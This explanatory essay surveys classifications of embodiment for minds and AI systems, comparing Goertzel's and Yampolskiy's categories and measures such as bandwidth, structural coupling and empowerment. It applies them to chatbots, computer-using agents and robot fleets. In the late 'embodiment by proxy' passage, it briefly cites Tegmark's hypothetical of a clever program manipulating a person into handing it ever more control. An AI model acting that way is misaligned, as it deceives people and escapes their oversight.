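# Kinds of embodiment in minds and machines: one body, many bodies, changing bodies or none

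## What kinds of embodiment can a mind have?

Embodiment is a mind's lasting association with a physical or simulated system through which it senses and acts. Humans and other animals each have one body for life. A program may instead control a fleet of robots, move from one robot to another, or have no body.

The attempt to sort such different minds goes back to "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), by the British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman. Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds* that Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He expected to find many discontinuities, and "not two but many extremes", with thermostats and engine speed controllers near one of them. He proposed describing each sort of mind by what it can and cannot do, then working out which mechanisms give it those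 abilities. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes in the space of minds extraterrestrial intelligence, forms of biological intelligence that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build.

Bodies have only a small place in Sloman's scheme. *The Universe of Minds* (2014), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, reproduces fifteen of Sloman's dividing properties, and only two plainly concern a body: whether the system is connected to an external environment, and whether it moves or stays put. Embodiment is the main dividing line in Ben Goertzel's *The Hidden Pattern* (2006), a book on the philosophy of mind that he wrote while designing an AI system called Novamente. He thinks much of the confusion in cognitive science and AI comes from treating features of human minds, such as having exactly one body, as features of minds in general.

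### Sensors, actuators and the parts of an AI system

A sensor, such as an eye, a microphone or a pressure pad, takes in information about the world. An actuator, such as a muscle or the motor of a wheel, changes the world. Actuators that handle objects, such as hands and robot grippers, are called manipulators.

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Its developers train it mainly to predict text, though many current models also take in images and sound. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes such a model as basically a machine for continuing text. Everything it does depends on its context window, the material it has before it at that moment. Training sets the weights, which determine how the network behaves, and anyone who has them can copy them exactly. Some developers release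 open-weight models, which the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as models whose parameters anyone can download.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own inputs and its own short-term memory. A thousand instances may share the same weights while handling unrelated conversations. Whether they are one mind or a thousand is debatable. Yampolskiy holds that two copies of a mind become different minds as soon as they take in different information, as identical twins do. On that view, the thousand instances are a thousand minds.

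A language model on its own only produces output. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. The harness puts the task and a description of the available tools in the context window, and the model continues the text. If the model's text contains a request, such as to open a file or run code, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context. The model continues from there, and the loop repeats. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* traces this arrangement to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In that field, an agent is a function that takes an observation and returns an action.

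The term "harness" has no settled meaning. Hugging Face uses "harness" for the loop and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, treat the two terms as synonyms. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for everything the model needs but does not itself supply, and notes that the new term has become popular without a single agreed definition. This wide sense is the useful one for questions about embodiment because it covers every channel through which a model gets information and has effects. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the equation agent = model + harness, and adds that the harness, not the model, determines what the agent can perceive and how it acts.

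That nearly describes sense organs and limbs. Whether this makes a harness a body depends on how much one requires of a body, and Goertzel required a lot.

### Intelligence, mind and pattern

Goertzel defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and a mind as the set of patterns associated with an intelligent system. He defines complexity as the amount of pattern in a thing, so both definitions depend on pattern.

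A process P is a pattern in an object X if P produces X from an input y, and P and y together are simpler than X. In symbols, P(y) = X and c(P, y) < c(X), where c measures complexity. For example, the first thousand terms of the series 1, 2, 4, 8, ... fill many pages, but the instruction "start at 1 and keep doubling" fills half a line, so the instruction is a pattern in the series. Goertzel uses the same series to show that patterns can depend on the observer, since the doubling is a pattern for a mind that knows some mathematics but may not be for a young child.

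Goertzel defines mind to include patterns inside an intelligent system and patterns that emerge between the system and its environment, including its tools and other intelligent systems. A pattern is emergent when it exists in several processes taken together but in none of them alone. For example, when someone does long division on paper, the procedure runs through brain, eye, hand and page, so an observer who studied only the brain would miss part of it. By this definition, a mind may extend beyond the skin, and the kinds of embodiment differ largely in where most of the patterns are.

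Intelligence and mind both come in degrees. Goertzel means "fuzzy" in the technical sense of fuzzy set theory, where things can belong to a set more or less, as people do to the set of tall people. A system can be somewhat intelligent, and a pattern can belong to a mind to some extent. As a result, very little falls entirely outside the definition, and Goertzel accepts that human society is a mind to an extent.

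The kinds of embodiment apply to what Goertzel calls modest-resources minds, those with limited memory and time. He contrasts them with theoretical designs such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which reaches maximal intelligence by assuming infinite computing power. A limited mind cannot examine every possibility, so it needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to remember and what to try, and a body can influence which ones it uses. Goertzel suggests that physical embodiment pushes a mind towards heuristics about geometry and energy, because those solve physical problems, while social life pushes it towards heuristics about agents and roles. He also expects an embodied mind to use bodily metaphors in much of its private thinking. These claims are plausible, but he offers them as general observations and reports no experiments to support them.

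### One body, several, changing ones or none

A singly embodied mind has a particular association with one physical system, its body. Humans and other animals are the standard case. On Goertzel's definition, the mind uses its body to sense the part of the world the body is in contact with, and it carries out all, or nearly all, of its direct actions through that body. Many of the patterns that make up the mind should also be patterns in the body. This last condition is the most demanding, since a program can send commands to a machine without meeting it.

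For Goertzel, a body can be simulated as long as it has the general properties of physicalness. The main one is a rich inflow of sensations that the mind can analyse only by relating them to one another and that are largely outside its direct control. The body of a character in a detailed virtual world could qualify, but a table of figures that the program can rewrite at any time could not, even inside a physical robot.

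A multiply embodied mind has the same sort of association with a set of two or more systems that are disconnected or nearly so. Goertzel counts systems as disconnected when the bandwidth between them, the rate at which information can flow, is vastly lower than the bandwidth between the parts within each system. A person's two hands do not count as two bodies because the nerves joining them to the rest of the body carry far too much information. Goertzel says only that a single computer program controlling a dozen robots at once "might be" multiply embodied, which is reasonable because the program would still have to meet the conditions about association and patterns.

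A flexibly embodied mind may have one or more bodies at a time but has no special attachment to any of them, and it switches between them by whatever criteria suit it. Goertzel gives the example of a person who enters a video game through powerful virtual-reality sensors and actuators. The person can play one character, then another, then a whole group, while remaining the same human mind.

The player in this example has a body of flesh the whole time, and Goertzel classes humans as singly embodied, so the player is flexibly embodied only with respect to the game. The definition also has a problem. If many of a mind's patterns are supposed to lie in its body, a mind that changes bodies must either lose those patterns at every change or keep them somewhere else. Goertzel later gave a reason to take the first possibility seriously. In a 2009 blog post, *Mind, Body and World*, he wrote that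 people think with their hearts, lungs and digestive systems as well as their brains, and that a human brain connected to a different sort of body would fairly quickly reorganise itself into something only marginally human. A flexibly embodied mind can therefore hardly be a human-like mind that is simply given more bodies. Its designers would have to build it from the start so that what matters to it survives a change of body.

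Finally, some minds need no body. Goertzel imagines one that only proves mathematical theorems and can communicate only in mathematics. Its sensations and actions would both consist of statements in a formal language. Such a mind can be called "non-embodied" even though it would still run on some physical machine.

Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, draws the same line for chat systems built on language models. These systems run on physical computers in data centres, but he calls them disembodied because they do not interact in continuous time with a lasting, spatially extended world through a body confined to one place in it. Timing is a large part of the contrast. A language model produces its output in separate steps, and an operator can pause the computation between steps for any length of time without changing the result, which is impossible with a child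 catching a ball. Shanahan limits his claim to systems of roughly early 2024 and sets aside later additions such as tool use, image input and memory between conversations, so his description fits a plain chat system better than a model that works through a harness. He also recognises robotic and virtual embodiment as real alternatives to the biological kind.

### Tools, companions and minds made of minds

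Goertzel uses his account of patterns to define a category that cuts across the others, the body-centred mind. Such a mind is particularly associated with a physical system, but most of its patterns emerge between that system and its environment, so the body is only part of what carries the mind. He treats the boundary between body-centredness and ordinary embodiment as fuzzy and finds some of each in humans. He thinks language moved humans away from strict embodiment and towards body-centredness, and that internet-connected neural implants might move them further.

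Goertzel classifies body-centred minds by what their defining patterns involve. A mind is tool-dependent if many of these patterns involve inanimate objects, and socially dependent if many involve other beings with significant minds of their own. Humans are both, since they use implements to shape their surroundings and diagrams and writing to remember and communicate, and the language in which they do much of their thinking gets much of its meaning from exchanges between people. Goertzel believed that cognitive science had drastically underestimated both forms of dependence, though he acknowledged that theorists had reached no consensus on the extent of either.

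The category needs a way to distinguish tools from body parts, and Goertzel proposes some rough marks of a body part. Its owner always keeps it, rather than picking it up for a task. It grows out of other body parts and is not found ready-made or built by a rational process. Its owner can both sense and act through it. Goertzel places an ordinary prosthetic limb between tool and body part, but considers one with good enough sensors and actuators definitely part of the body. A prosthesis doesn't grow out of other body parts, so he evidently doesn't regard growth as essential, and he notes that some human body parts also fail one or another of the tests. The growth test is nearly useless for machines, because engineers build all their parts. The remaining tests are how permanently a component stays with the system and whether the system can both sense and act through it.

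A mindplex is a mind made up at least partly of other minds. In Goertzel's main example, which is hypothetical, a massive AI system takes part in online discussions around the world to help humanity achieve its essential goals, and the people and the system together form what he calls a global brain mindplex. Human society may already be a weaker example. The definition doesn't specify a body, so a mindplex may have one body, many bodies or none.

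Goertzel shows how the labels combine by comparing the populations of the Earth and the United States. Each is a mindplex to some degree, with many separate human bodies. But Americans deal constantly with people elsewhere, so very many of the patterns in the American "mind" run between Americans and foreigners. He therefore calls the United States population more multiply body-centred and the Earth's population, whose patterns stay more within its own set of bodies, more multiply embodied.

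### Humans, Novamente and the case for flexible embodiment

In Goertzel's full classification, the human mind is singly embodied, singly body-centred, dependent on tools and society, and capable of language. It is also "conservatively structured", meaning that it cannot make large changes to itself without huge effort, if at all. He planned for Novamente to be flexibly embodied, flexibly body-centred and radically self-modifying. Like humans, it would depend on tools and society and be capable of language, but it would also have what he calls telepathy, the direct exchange of thoughts between minds without putting them into words. This was the plan for the finished system; by his own account, the version that existed in 2006 was highly incomplete.

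He called single embodiment and the lack of telepathy "profound shortcomings", and saw no need to build them into machines when digital technology offers a way around them. He claimed that the path to highly intelligent software will be shorter and simpler without these limits. He also claimed that much of human self-centredness and parochialism comes from having a single body and no direct access to other minds. He expected beings that could exchange bodies and thoughts to develop a psychology of oneness and sharing.

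Both claims are conjectures, and Goertzel calls the comparison with the human arrangement tentative. He acknowledges that the approach could have hidden problems and that there was no mathematical framework for finding them in advance, so he planned to build such systems and see. He was prepared to build something more humanlike if the experiments favoured single embodiment, though he thought this unlikely.

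Goertzel's conjectures about flexible embodiment are hard to assess because he never considers it alone. He recommends combining it with telepathy and a process that searches a population of minds for useful features and builds new minds from them. Most of his ethical argument depends on telepathy and the sharing of minds. It is not obvious why a system that switched freely between a hundred robots, but exchanged no thoughts with anyone, would be less self-centred than a person. In his argument about thought, Goertzel holds that a body gives a limited mind useful heuristics, but he does not explain why a mind that settles in no particular body would acquire them as well as one that stays in the same body. Experiments on robots and software agents can test parts of both arguments.

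### The same scheme in Yampolskiy's summary

Many readers know Goertzel's categories from the short list in Yampolskiy's survey of ways to classify minds. Yampolskiy defines each of the first three kinds by what a mind controls, and leaves out Goertzel's conditions about particular association and where the patterns lie.

| Kind of mind | Goertzel | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Singly embodied | Has a particular association with one physical or simulated system, which holds many of the mind's patterns | Controls a single system |
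| Multiply embodied | Has the same association with a set of systems that exchange far less information with each other than flows within each | Controls a number of disconnected systems |
| Flexibly embodied | Has one or more bodies at a time, switches between them and has no special attachment to any | Controls a changing number of systems |
| Non-embodied | Has no need of a body; may sense and act purely in formal statements | Resides in a physical substrate but does not use a body in the traditional way |
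| Body-centred | Has a particular association with a body, but consists mostly of patterns between body and environment | Consists of patterns emergent between a physical system and the environment |
| Mindplex | Consists at least partly of units that are minds | Is a set of collaborating units, each of them a mind |

Yampolskiy also omits tool-dependent and socially dependent minds, and he lists "quantum" and "classical" as two further kinds of embodiment. Goertzel had treated the underlying physics as a question basically independent of the others.

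Part of the explanation may be that Yampolskiy uses a less demanding idea of embodiment. He equates minds with software and represents each one as a string of binary digits. Because a string alone is not a mind, he adds an embodiment requirement, which he considers met once there is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In this sense Goertzel's theorem-prover is embodied whenever it runs, even though it belongs under "non-embodied" in the list a few pages later.

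The two versions can put the same system in different classes. A capable program on a warehouse server might have fifty robots available but operate only one at a time, choosing whichever is nearest to each job. Yampolskiy's wording makes it singly embodied, because it always controls exactly one system, while Goertzel's makes it flexibly embodied, because it isn't tied to any particular robot and switches whenever that suits the job. The difference matters when a robot breaks down, because a mind with only that body can no longer act, whereas this program can send another robot.

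Leaving out the patterns changes how other cases are classified. A pilot who flies three drones from a desk controls three disconnected systems, so she is multiply embodied on Yampolskiy's wording. Goertzel would more naturally call her a singly embodied person with three tools, because she sees the drones' pictures with her own eyes, steers with her own hands, and leaves the aircraft behind when her shift ends. That description would gradually fit less well as her equipment improved. With a headset and controls as rich as those in his video-game example, she would begin to count as flexibly embodied, though Goertzel doesn't say at what point the change occurs.

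## Which kind of embodiment does a given system have?

Whether the drone pilot counts as singly or flexibly embodied depends on how rich her equipment is, so classifying her requires a measurement. Researchers have proposed several measures, some of which help to count bodies while others gauge how closely a system interacts with its surroundings. The same system can score high on one measure and zero on another.

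### Counting bodies by bandwidth

Goertzel requires the bandwidth between separate bodies to be "vastly less" than the bandwidth within each. Suppose a company owns twelve warehouse robots. Inside each robot, the cameras, motors and onboard computer exchange 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second. Any two robots exchange 1 megabit (a million bits) per second by radio. That is 1,000 times less, so the data that moves within one robot in a second would take almost 17 minutes to reach another. By this test the robots are twelve bodies, and one mind with the right association to all of them would be multiply embodied.

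However, "vastly less" has no threshold. If the company raised the radio links to 100 Mbit/s, the ratio would fall to 10 to 1, and Goertzel gives no way to tell whether the twelve bodies had become one. The ratio also depends on which links one compares. A robot in contact with all eleven others sends 11 Mbit/s in total, which lowers the ratio from 1,000 to 1 to about 91 to 1. Inside the robot, the cameras may produce most of the data, while the gripper needs perhaps 1 Mbit/s of commands. Someone who compared the gripper's link with the cameras' would have to call the gripper a separate body from the arm that holds it.

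The test for separate bodies works less well when robots share a controller. Suppose each robot sends its full camera picture to a central computer at 1 Gbit/s and receives commands at the same rate. Information can then pass from one robot to another through the computer as fast as it moves within either of them. The robots therefore fail the test, even though Goertzel's own example of what might be multiple embodiment is a program controlling a dozen robots.

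We could try to fix the measure by ignoring the controller and counting only the direct links between robots, but we would then have to ignore the brain when measuring a person. The brain is the main route by which information passes between the hands, so the hands would count as nearly separate bodies. Treating the robots differently from the hands therefore requires a reason unrelated to bandwidth. Sensible ones include that each robot can drive off on its own and that it keeps working when another breaks down.

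### Effects in both directions

The bandwidth test also assumes that there is a body to count. In *On Bots and Bacteria*, Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues define embodiment in a way that applies equally to robots, software and living cells. A system X is embodied in an environment E if, at every time when both exist, some of E's possible states can perturb (change) the state of X, and some of X's possible states can perturb the state of E. The definition draws on "structural coupling", a concept from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Under this definition, physical matter counts only so far as it affects the relation between system and environment.

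Their model case is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which alternates between swimming smoothly (running) and turning at random (tumbling). Chemicals that attract the bacterium suppress tumbling, so it tends to keep going while conditions improve. This simple mechanism lets it follow nutrient gradients over five orders of magnitude of concentration.

Quick and colleagues were building Phenomorph, a program that interacted with web pages as the bacterium interacts with its liquid. Keywords that the user chose took the place of nutrients and stimulated a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The overall activity of the cells determined how likely the program was to run or tumble, and it did both by following links. Phenomorph responded to its surroundings in varied ways, but at that stage it could not home in on information as the bacterium homes in on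 food. It also barely met the definition, because following links changed which page it was reading but hardly changed the web, whereas a bacterium uses up the nutrients it finds.

The definition sets no minimum size for either effect, so even a stone in a stream counts as embodied, because the water wears the stone down and the stone deflects the water. Quick and colleagues accept that embodiment in their sense doesn't guarantee any interesting interaction. They suggest measuring its degree by the complexity of the relation between system and environment over all possible interactions, with bandwidth and computing power as contributing factors, but they give no worked figures.

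*Embodiment and Computational Creativity* (Guckelsberger, Kantosalo and colleagues, 2021) takes structural coupling as the minimum for embodiment and adds more demanding types, most of them from the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke. A system has historical embodiment if its present state results from past interactions with its environment. Physical embodiment requires a body that exerts and undergoes force, and virtual embodiment requires a simulated body in a simulated world. An organismoid system has a shape and senses like those of a living thing, and an organismic system maintains its own organisation and boundary, as a cell does. These types overlap, so a humanoid robot that learns from experience belongs to several of them.

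None of these types concerns the number of bodies, so they supplement Goertzel's categories rather than replace them. They also distinguish between different claims that people make with the word "embodied". When Guckelsberger and colleagues sorted 36 papers on creative computer systems, they found that most did not explicitly define embodiment, and they usually had to infer the type from the system's features.

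### Degree of body and degree of intertwining

*A Taxonomy of Embodiment in the AI Era* (2024) measures embodiment on two scales instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. The degree of body is the proportion of aspects of an environment that an agent can sense and affect. The degree of intertwining is the proportion that it senses and affects through sensing, thinking and acting that depend on one another. An agent that can neither sense nor affect its environment has a degree of body of zero and counts as non-embodied.

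A robot can have excellent sensors and motors and still score low on intertwining if it makes little use of one to guide the other. Most self-driving cars rank low on this scale in the taxonomy despite their many sensors, because their software usually proceeds from sensing to thinking to acting. Industrial arms that have few sensors and cannot move around score low on both scales. Arms that steer their grippers by a live camera image or use force feedback to avoid collisions score higher.

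The taxonomy also distinguishes the agent from the mediator, the thing whose sensors and actuators the agent uses. Someone who drives a telepresence robot, a mobile machine with a camera and screen, is embodied twice in the physical world, in her own body and through the robot. The drone pilot likewise has her own body and three mediators, each of which gives her a limited view and limited control. The boundary between agent and mediator is partly a matter of choice. The Umeå researchers treat the old operating system MS-DOS as an agent and the personal computer as its mediator, but accept that one could equally treat the two as one embodied agent.

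Nobody can list all the aspects of the physical world, and the researchers acknowledge that the proportions may be impossible to estimate. They also acknowledge that their definitions make a blind person "less embodied" than a sighted one, other things being equal, even though the blind person's hearing may be more closely tied to thought and action. The definitions give no rule for weighing the lack of sight against such a tie.

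Scores also depend on the size of the environment. A program that can read and rewrite every cell of a small table can sense and affect everything in its environment, so it gets the highest possible embodiment score, although Goertzel would say it has no body. The scales are therefore most reliable for comparing agents in the same environment, such as two robots in one warehouse.

### Empowerment

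Empowerment produces exact numbers, at least in simple worlds. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) treats the world as a communication channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. If the actions make no difference to the readings, no signal gets through. If the agent can reliably bring about either of two situations that it can tell apart, it can send itself one bit.

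The measure has two steps. Let a stand for a sequence of n actions and s for the sensor reading after those n steps. Mutual information is the average number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions:

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent chooses a, p(s|a) is the probability of the reading s given those actions, p(s) is the overall probability of that reading, and the sum runs over all pairs of a and s. Empowerment is the largest value that this quantity can take when the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities it likes:

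E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, it measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. A robot parked all night keeps its empowerment as long as it is able to move.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, work out an example on an endless grid of squares. At each step the agent can stay where it is or move one square left, right, forward or back, and a sensor gives its exact position. Because the moves and the sensor are free of noise, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. After n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares, which gives 5 after one step and 13 after two. With a sensor that gives only its row, the agent can bring about 2n + 1 different readings.

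| Agent | Readings after one step | Empowerment | Readings after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves and senses its exact position | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Moves and senses only its row | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Moves but has no sensor | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
| Senses its exact position but cannot move | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

The agent that senses only its row can make the same moves as the agent with the full sensor. It loses 0.74 bits in the first step because moving left, moving right and staying still all give the same reading. Adding actuators wouldn't help unless they changed something the agent could sense.

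The two-step case also shows why the definition needs a maximum. The 25 possible sequences of two actions end on only 13 squares, and more sequences lead to some squares than to others. Five return the agent to its starting square, for instance, while only one takes it two squares forward. An agent that chose all 25 sequences equally often would transmit 3.54 bits. To transmit the maximum of 3.70 bits, it has to end on each of the 13 squares equally often.

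Empowerment depends on the surroundings as well as the body. In the same grid, an agent far from any object has an empowerment of 5.93 bits over five steps. Klyubin and colleagues then add a box. If the agent can push the box and sense its position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent can produce more combinations of its own position and the box's. A fixed box blocks some routes and lowers empowerment slightly, to 5.86 bits at worst. If the agent can push the box but can't sense it, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere.

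In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues designed an agent's actuators with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidates and keeps the best. The agent's sensor had 16 possible readings, which gave a rough direction to a signal source. Near the source, four kinds of movement were enough to give the agent 4 bits of empowerment over four steps, the most that 16 readings allow. Far from it, the agent couldn't travel far enough in four steps to change the direction much. Its empowerment there reached only 2.81 bits, and the algorithm cut the kinds of movement to two or three, so the best set of actuators depended on where the agent was.

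Empowerment counts only effects the agent can sense, so it is a poor guide to how the agent affects others. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Similarly, a program that could open a dam's gates but received no information about the gates or the water would have zero empowerment over the dam, even though it could flood the valley.

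We also can't tell from a system's empowerment score how many bodies it has. A program that steers twelve robots on twelve separate grids and senses all their positions can produce 5¹² (244,140,625) different readings in one step, which is 27.9 bits. A single machine that could reach that many distinguishable positions in one step would have the same score. Empowerment measures how much a system's sensors and actuators achieve together, so we still need Goertzel's test to count the bodies.

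Exact calculation takes a lot of computation when action sequences are long. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that the number of sequences grows as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of steps. Five actions over ten steps give almost 9.8 million sequences. A language model chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. With 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token outputs.

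*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) instead estimates a related quantity, "effective empowerment", from records of what such agents did. This is the mutual information between an agent's actions and their outcomes, averaged over the situations the agent actually gets into. It measures the influence of the agent's usual behaviour, which may be well below the most the agent could achieve. The paper proposes effective empowerment as a stand-in for ability. If rewards are spread evenly over all the states of a world, it sets a lower limit on the agent's average reward. That is a strong assumption, because real tasks usually reward a few particular outcomes.

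### A chatbot and a computer-using agent

A plain chatbot easily passes the test of Quick and colleagues, because the user's message changes the text in its context window and its reply changes what appears on the user's screen. Under the Umeå taxonomy, it therefore has a slight physical embodiment, mediated by the computer. The taxonomy also mentions a description in which the chatbot lives in a virtual world made of text and the chat window provides its senses and actions. By Goertzel's definition, the chatbot is non-embodied or nearly so. It resembles his theorem-prover, except that its sensations and actions are ordinary sentences rather than formal ones.

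Shanahan also classes such systems as disembodied. He points out that an operator can pause them without changing their output. Other systems can be tested the same way, by pausing them and checking whether they lose anything.

Shanahan argues that a system made of separate, interruptible steps wouldn't necessarily be limited to momentary awareness, which the psychologist William James likened to the spark of a glow-worm. The context window makes the recent past available at every step, and the model's computations predict what comes next. Nothing in the design limits the system to the present instant, so disembodiment alone doesn't settle what its relation to time would be.

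Shanahan thinks the lack of a body matters mainly because people learned to use words such as "consciousness" among beings who share a world with them. A bee or an octopus is strange, but people can still meet it in that world. A chatbot uses far more humanlike language but is stranger in almost every other respect. He acknowledges, as a counterargument, that people in every culture have spoken of ghosts, angels and gods as having minds. He places chatbots at the very edge of where talk of consciousness makes sense.

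A chatbot's empowerment also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Each token that a language model produces becomes part of the context it reads at the next step. If the whole context window counts as its sensor, a model with 50,000 tokens to choose from has 15.6 bits of empowerment after one token, because it can read its own writing. If only messages from outside count, it has none until the user replies, and then only as much as the reply reveals about what it wrote. Klyubin and colleagues allow an agent's memory to count among its later readings, so their definition permits either answer. The second is more useful for judging embodiment, since a channel that never leaves the system involves no environment.

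A computer-using agent is a language model whose harness sends it screenshots and lets it move the pointer, click and type. This gives it much more of a body than a chatbot has. The agent has to interpret much on the screen that it doesn't control, such as a page that loads slowly or a window that covers another. The pause test gives a mixed result. A document will still be there if the agent pauses overnight, but an auction will close and a website may log the agent out.

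Goertzel would still ask whether the agent is attached to this particular computer. Usually it isn't, since a harness can start a new virtual computer for each task and delete it afterwards. An agent that uses several at once, or switches between them as it likes, is flexibly embodied. The embodiment is weak because few of the patterns that make up the agent are in the virtual computer. Most come from the trained model, and many of the rest are in the model's interactions with files, programs and websites, so "tool-dependent" describes the agent at least as well.

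### A robot and a robot fleet

A single robot senses and acts in one place, can't pause while it is falling, and has zero empowerment if its cameras and other sensors fail. To be singly embodied, it must also have a particular association with that one body, which is less clear because software is easy to copy. Suppose an engineer moves the robot's software to an identical machine. If it works just as well there, it is suited to a type of body and not to that individual one. If it had learned the looseness of one worn gearbox and the slight tilt of one camera, it would have to relearn those details after the move. A person's attachment to a body is far stronger than that, and current robots could fall anywhere between full interchangeability and a person's degree of attachment.

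The word "fleet" covers several arrangements. If one program receives all the camera pictures and commands every motor, the fleet may be one multiply embodied mind, though the difficulty about shared controllers still applies. If the program switches between robots from job to job, it is closer to flexible embodiment. In many designs, a central program only hands out jobs and each robot navigates on its own. Such a fleet is to some degree a mindplex if the robots are intelligent enough to count as minds. Otherwise, the robots are something like tools that the central program uses.

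In another arrangement, each robot runs its own copy of the same model, with no central program. It is hard to say how many minds there are, though the bodies are easy to count because the robots exchange little or nothing.

### Weights, instance or character

In a system built on a language model, "the mind" could be the weights, an instance, or the character the model plays, which is a personality with a name, a manner and perhaps a life story. Shanahan notes that chat models can take on an endless variety of characters when suitably prompted, so one set of weights can produce many of them. A developer can also replace the model behind a character while keeping its name and instructions, so the character can outlast several sets of weights.

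The choice changes the classification:

| System | The mind is the weights | The mind is the instance | The mind is the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Non-embodied, with thousands of conversations at once | Non-embodied, with one conversation | Non-embodied, though it may claim a body in a story |
| Computer-using agent | Weakly embodied in many virtual computers at once | Flexibly embodied if it can change computers | Moves with its name, instructions and saved memories |
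| One robot with its own copy of a model | Has this body, and another wherever a copy runs | Singly embodied | Singly embodied if it appears only there |
| Twelve robots, each with its own copy | Multiply embodied | Twelve singly embodied minds | One mind with twelve bodies if they share one character and its memories |

The weights are the hardest of the three to treat as embodied. Users' messages change the context but not the weights, so during ordinary use the environment doesn't perturb the weights in the sense that Quick and colleagues require. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) make a related objection to calling language models agents. They argue that an agent must be a product of its own activity, whereas a language model isn't even directly affected by what it does. They add that it doesn't generate its own goals and isn't the continuing source of its interaction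 with the world.

Barandiaran and Almendros grant that language models have other kinds of embodiment: a textual embodiment in the writing that trained them, extended digital interfaces, and a computational embodiment that consumes large resources. These belong to different parts of the system. The training text shaped the weights, the interface belongs to an instance in use, and whatever machines are running the instance at the time do the computing. None of these gives the models a biological body or one that senses and moves, which both authors say they lack.

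An instance is a better candidate, because its context changes with every message and its output can change the world that the next message comes from. But it isn't tied to particular hardware. An operator can copy a conversation's text to another machine with the same weights and continue there with no loss. If the operator does this twice and the two conversations then diverge, there are two instances with a shared past. On Yampolskiy's view of copies, they are two minds from that point on.

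A character is even less tied to any one machine, and for some purposes it is what people care about. Someone who talks to a named assistant every day probably thinks of it as the same assistant after the company updates the model. But a character's only sensors and actuators are those of the instances that play it. It would be odd to call twelve robots one mind with twelve bodies if they shared a name but no memories, since if someone told one of them a secret, the other eleven would have no record of it.

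The instance together with its harness is therefore the most useful unit for questions about what a system can sense and do at a given moment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* defines its agents in much the same way, since the behaviour it measures depends on both the model and the prompt, which may include instructions and memories. The same weights with a different prompt would be a different agent and could have different empowerment.

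### People as senses and limbs

Some authors argue that chatbots already have bodies, because people have sensed the world for them and continue to act for them. The Umeå taxonomy uses the term "off-line embodiment" for a language model's ability to create an illusion of human perception. In the taxonomy's example, ChatGPT was asked how milk tastes just after an orange, and it described a sour, curdled flavour and an unpleasant texture. It had tasted nothing and was drawing on what many people had written about such experiences. The taxonomy suggests that ChatGPT could therefore be said to sense the physical world indirectly. That stretches its own definition of degree of body, which concerns what an agent can sense and affect in its environment, because the model cannot use past descriptions of taste to find out whether the milk in front of the user has gone off.

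"Embodiment by proxy" is the same paper's term for cases where a program affects the world by using humans as "extended arms". Its more alarming example, from the physicist Max Tegmark, is a very clever program that manipulates a person into giving it more and more control. But computers can also control part of the world through people without deceiving them, as they already do when people and whole companies adapt their behaviour to decisions made by computers.

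The idea needs some limit, because a printed recipe also gets people to act. Unlike a recipe, a chatbot can learn the result. If it suggests a cream for a rash and the user describes the skin to it the next day, the user has provided both an action and an observation. This channel carries little data. Someone who types forty words a minute supplies about four characters a second, or about 32 bits per second at eight bits each. The warehouse robot carries about 30 million times as much internally.

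*But aren’t the Chatbots already embodied?*, a Donders Institute blog post by Siddharth Chaturvedi, describes a much slower loop. A chatbot's answer influences what a user does, and the resulting change in the world eventually enters the training data for the next generation of the model. Users also send signals by liking, disliking or ignoring answers. Chaturvedi argues that this cycle closely mirrors reinforcement learning, and that critics who say chatbots have no body have assumed that sensing and acting must happen at about the same pace.

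He is right that slowness alone doesn't rule out a body. But the instance that gave the answer is gone long before the retraining, so the feedback loop never closes for that instance. It closes only if the mind is a whole line of models, each with new weights. Even then, the effect of any single answer is mixed with a vast amount of other text and would be almost impossible to recover, so the answer gives close to zero empowerment. The resemblance to reinforcement learning doesn't establish that the system has a body either, since programs also learn board games from rewards without needing one.

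Paid help would make the loop faster. Suppose a software agent with a budget hires a courier to go to a shop, set the sign in the window to "open" or "closed" as the agent instructs, and send back a photograph. If the courier always complies, the agent gains one bit of empowerment over the sign. If the sign ends up wrong one time in ten, whichever instruction the agent gave, the empowerment falls to 1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.53 bits. It is zero if the courier ignores the instruction, or if no photograph comes back, even when the sign is right.

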